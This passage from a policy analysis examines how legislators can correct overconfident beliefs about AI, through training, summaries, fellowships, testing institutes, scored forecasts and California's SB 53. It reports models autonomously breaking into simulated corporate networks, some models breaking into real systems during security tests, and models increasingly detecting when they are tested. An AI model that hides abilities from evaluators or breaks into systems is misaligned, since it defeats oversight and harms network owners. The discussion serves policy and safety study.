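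Explaining therefore seems to reduce confidence more reliably than it changes opinions. That could still be useful for lawmakers. A senator who discovers that she cannot explain how a website would check a visitor's age could still aim to protect children online, but ask an engineer how to do it. However, the explanation experiments did not measure whether people sought advice, and their participants were not officials. Politicians who have to explain a bill in public may also react differently, since admitting confusion can hurt them politically.

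### What a trial of AI training would need to measure

None of these experiments taught officials about AI. Courses on AI for policymakers exist, such as the boot camps Stanford University has run for congressional staff. A factual test at the end of such a course would show whether people had learned something, but it could miss the overconfidence that Rinehart warned about.

Suppose legislators are 60 percent sure of each of ten beliefs about AI before a briefing, and five of the beliefs are true. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.26. After the briefing, six of their ten beliefs are true, but they are 90 percent sure of each, and their score worsens to 0.33. The briefing would still look like a success on a test that only counts right answers. Friedman's two-minute exercise, by contrast, made officials less certain but hardly better informed.

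A trial could detect both effects if participants gave their answers as probabilities. The Inter-American Development Bank's design would suit such a trial, because everyone takes the course and only the timing of the test is random. The organisers would also have to test people again some months later, with new questions. Knowledge of tax reminder letters stays useful for years, but much of what a legislator learned in 2024 about what AI models could not do would be wrong by now, and a legislator who remembered it all could be worse off than one who had forgotten it.

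Voluntary courses may also fail to attract the most confident legislators. Organisers could avoid this by adding the material to training that new members already attend, much as the Pakistani academy made its workshop compulsory.

Researchers might learn most by measuring whether members seek advice after a course. They could borrow the method that Hjort and colleagues used in Brazil, and offer legislators an hour with an independent AI specialist in exchange for something they value. If a course raised members' scores but made them less willing to make that trade, it might leave them worse prepared for questions it had not covered.

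## Advisory bodies for AI and what each can correct

Legislators can now get independent advice about AI from several kinds of organisation, most of them founded since 2023. Some summarise research for people who have no time to read it, and others test AI models directly. A few researchers compare what advisers and officials predicted with what happened. Some laws also require officials to recheck the assumptions behind a rule after it takes effect.

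These jobs correct different errors. A summary helps an official who knows too little, but one who already feels sure may never read it. A test can disprove a particular belief about what a model can do. Scoring old predictions shows who has been too certain, and a scheduled review can remove a provision based on a mistaken belief, even if the people who wrote the law still believe it.

### Summaries and fellowships

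At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a shared summary of the science. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, whose second edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft, as did AI companies and campaign groups. China was among the nominating countries, but the United States was not. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies.

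Like the Office of Technology Assessment, the project shows its drafts to people who are likely to object. But nobody has tested whether the finished report changes what officials believe. The report also ages quickly, so the project issued two shorter updates in late 2025 rather than wait a year.

The UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing any. The United States voted against the members' appointment in early 2026. The panel is too new to have much of a record, and a government that opposed it may give its findings little attention.

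Reports like these reach only people who look for them, while fellowships put a specialist in a legislator's office. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, the Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress and federal agencies, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains conservative staff. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer, and congressional staff are under similar pressure. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, said staff come to him because their boss wants to do "something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

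A fellow can question a member's mistaken idea before the member has defended it in public. But a fellow works for the member and can't easily publish a disagreement. Zelizer's experiments suggest that a fellow's knowledge could spread through an office, though no trial has tested whether fellows make members less overconfident about AI.

### Bodies that test AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has probably tested more AI models than any other government body. Between its creation in 2023 and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. The government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for specialists.

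AISI is not fully independent. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. AISI depends on companies to give it models before release, and it cannot block a release.

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, within the federal standards agency, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with companies, but the department also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and easier to hijack. The finding may well be right, but it suited a department that promotes American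 AI, so it would be more convincing if a body with no stake in the result confirmed it.

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can check things that a government tester may never see, such as how staff monitor unreleased models. That matters because a model no customer had used played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face breach. However, the company decides what the evaluators see and often what they can publish. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this condition, which at least let readers take it into account.

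### Whether AI could break into a well-defended network

In early 2026 an official might reasonably have believed that AI could not break into a well-defended company network. Each kind of advice could have helped correct that belief, or at least made the official less certain of it.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI models were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". An official looking for a summary would have found that claim, but it was stronger than the evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world, and in laboratory tests models lost track of long attacks or failed to recover from simple errors. A lack of reported attacks does not prove that models were incapable of them.

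Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already made a related forecast. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called the development of fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of about 25 to 35 percent on the British government's official scale. At the midpoint of 30 percent, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.09 if nobody develops such an attack by the deadline and 0.49 if somebody does.

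The analysts also warned that technical surprise was likely. But they called such attacks unlikely and then immediately wrote, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A minister who remembered only that last statement would have been more certain than the analysts.

AISI could test the belief directly. In April it reported a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Because the simulation lacked many normal defences, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against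 well-defended networks.

So in April the right answer to the official was that nobody knew. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts the improvement could be luck.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from an American security company. The NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded every time, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

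| | Reported in April 2026 | Reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, following many good security practices |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Automated protection | Little or none | Yes |
| People watching for intruders | None | None |
| Successful attempts | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. A much lower rate, though, is hard to reconcile with the result. The median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

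*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No staff or defensive AI responded to the attack, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, had no real users or cloud services. But Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved the results.

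Whether the December test disproved the official's belief therefore depends on what "well-defended" means. If it means good security settings and automated protection, the belief now looks wrong. If it also means people who notice an intruder and respond, the test did not settle the question. A committee could have asked the official in February to define the term and say what result would change their mind. That would have taken almost no effort and stopped the official from adding conditions to the definition after each test.

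Other evidence should prevent an overreaction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a security company's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but added that the attackers were using no new weaknesses. An official who concluded in December that AI was already defeating well-run companies every day would still have been overconfident.

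### What tests can miss

A model's successful break-in is better evidence of what it can do than a failed one. Success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, while failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little computation or the wrong tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A committee told that a model failed should ask how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

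Timing is another weakness. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and published the result about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. In August, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The company therefore had evidence against the official's belief more than three months before AISI published its result. A legislator who did not wait for an independent test to learn about the danger would have had to trust OpenAI's account of its own product.

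Testing can also cause harm, as the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the summer of 2026 showed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Meta's models also reached real systems during security tests, and that most of the break-ins used simple means. A government that asks for more realistic tests also has to ask how the testers will contain them.

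### How advisers' own predictions have fared

The advisers were surprised too. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had already revised its forecasts once that year. It measures progress by how long a human expert would need to complete the cybersecurity tasks that models can do. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved even faster (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

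AISI's revision of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 makes a large difference over a year. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2^(12/8), or 2.8, in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or 5.9. A government that planned its defences around the first estimate would have prepared for less than half the yearly growth implied by the second. But AISI stated its estimate as a number and published the correction within months, which few officials do.

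The best record of AI predictions comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had outstanding results in earlier tournaments, and specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. They estimated the probability that certain events would happen by given dates, such as an AI model winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students.

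AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3 percent and specialists at 8.6 percent. Participants also estimated how likely AI models were to reach the scores they later achieved on three standard tests.

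| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One question cannot prove bad calibration, because events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because all four stem from the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models.

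Across all 38 questions with known answers, AI specialists and general forecasters were about equally accurate, so these results do not mean that legislators should always trust the specialists more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, including the price of hydrogen made with renewable power. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Committees can easily apply this by asking several advisers separately for a probability and taking the middle answer before the advisers hear each other.

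In a newer study by the same institute, most specialists in biology and biosecurity expected AI models to match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems only after 2030. Tests then indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team in 2025. The specialists were wrong about what existing models could do, so a briefing on current test results would have corrected them.

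Longer-range predictions have changed too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares surveys that asked AI researchers when AI would match humans. The median answer was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The review raises the question of whether researchers were learning from progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2061 estimate doesn't fit that habit, because it was more than 40 years away.

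The wording of the question also has a large effect. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but the median date for automating every occupation was 2116. A legislator who hears either date alone will think the field is much surer than it is. The institute now questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, which should show who changes their mind when the evidence changes.

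Legislatures could keep such records themselves. A committee could ask each witness for the probability of a few events happening by set dates, and publish the results a year later. It would have to include the witnesses who turned out to be right, or it would only punish witnesses for giving numbers. The results would not settle every dispute. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

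### California's veto and second law

Lawmakers can also ask experts to examine the assumptions behind a bill. California did this after a dispute over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if their failures contributed to a catastrophe.

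Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give people a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading. Newsom asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

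Their working group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and a final report in June. It recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. It warned against relying on training computation alone to decide which models to regulate. It took no position on any particular bill.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects staff who raise concerns. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. SB 53 leaves out the shutdown requirement, the audits and most of the liability in SB 1047.

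The report probably influenced the new law's contents. Wiener's first version of SB 53, early in 2025, mainly protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing centre. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents after the final report came out, and said he was following its recommendations. But the liability provisions were already gone before the working group finished, so the report cannot explain their removal. A draft from that summer also included audits, which the legislature later removed.

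It is less clear that the report corrected anybody's beliefs. SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It does almost nothing about the small models that had worried Newsom. He may have changed his mind about them, or his real objection may have been to the costs and lawsuits that SB 1047 would have brought. Technology companies had fought that bill hard, while Anthropic supported SB 53. The report may have mattered mostly as a text that two politicians who had disagreed could both accept.

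The choice of advisers also affects how much such a group can correct. A governor who picks someone who already agrees with him is less likely to hear that he is mistaken. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 before the veto and had founded an AI company. Neither fact made the advice wrong, and the group's recommendations were stricter than many companies wanted.

The EU's scientific panel has a more formal way to challenge officials. It can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. If they think a model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can alert the Commission and ask it to demand information from the developer. The panel can therefore act without waiting for an official to feel uncertain, which the Office of Technology Assessment could seldom do. The Commission still decides how to respond, and the panel is too new for us to know whether it would contradict the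 Commission in public.

### Industry influence and expert disagreement

Many of the people who best understand AI models work for the companies that sell them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. Not all of that lobbying concerned AI, but the total is slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's last annual budget in today's money. When Congress has no experts of its own, it relies on company briefings. Some critics say that fellowships also often have links to the technology industry.

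Excluding companies would remove useful knowledge along with the bias. Much of what Bengio and colleagues report about AI in real cyberattacks comes from AI companies, because the companies can see how customers use their models. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem when it refused a brief from the maker of COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson's answer, that a reader can accept a company's facts and still take its interest into account, applies here too. This works better if somebody without that interest can check the facts, as AISI did when its December results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of its own models.

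Disagreement among experts who have no commercial interest is harder to deal with. The senior advisers to Bengio's report include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to spread slowly like earlier technologies. The report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. This is an honest answer, since nobody can settle the question yet, and it should make readers who were sure of one outcome less confident. But legislators can also quote the part that fits their existing view, as both sides did with the Office of Technology Assessment's reports.

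Advisers can help by separating questions that a test could answer soon from those that will stay open for years. A committee can learn whether a model broke into a test network even if Hinton and Narayanan disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table lists the new bodies alongside the older ones. Most of the evidence comes from single cases. Only the studies of briefings, training and forecasting feedback compared people who received help with people who did not.

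| Arrangement | Error it can catch | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment office | Agencies' overconfident claims about their own plans | The 1983 polygraph study found only four studies of screening, all seriously flawed | A confident committee chair need not ask for a study |
| Neutral expert in court | A judge's misunderstanding of scientific evidence | The breast implant panel's conclusion matched that of a later scientific committee | Judges rarely appoint one, and a good panel is slow and expensive |
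| Court fact-finding with experts on both sides | False assumptions about how a technology works | The government did not challenge the 1996 findings about the internet on appeal | It comes after the law has passed, and one side may have few experts |
| Citizens' board | Exaggeration by rival experts | The Cambridge board agreed unanimously after about 100 hours of work | The hazard proved small, so the case was an easy test |
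| International scientific summary | Ignorance, and the belief that experts agree | Wide review, but no test of its effect on readers | It goes out of date within months |
| Fellows in Congress | Mistakes in a member's office before the member takes a public position | Briefings of state legislators also influenced their office mates | Fellows depend on the member and often on outside money |
| Government testing institute | A false belief about what an AI model can do | AISI's results in April and December 2026 | Artificial conditions, and companies control access |
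| Evaluators inside companies | A company's overconfidence in its own safeguards | METR's review of GPT-5 went beyond testing the finished model | The company can limit what they see and publish |
| Scored predictions | Overprecision in advisers and officials | Two minutes of feedback improved officials' scores in Friedman's experiment | Few answers arrive quickly, and nobody knows how long the improvement lasts |
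| Expert group before a law | Untested assumptions in a bill | SB 53 adopted several of the California group's recommendations | Politicians choose the experts and which advice to follow |
| Scheduled review of a law | Assumptions that have gone out of date | The NIH relaxed its DNA rules as evidence came in | Somebody has to want the change |
| Training for officials | Poor judgment of evidence | Trained officials in Pakistan responded more to the results of a trial | It may raise confidence faster than knowledge |
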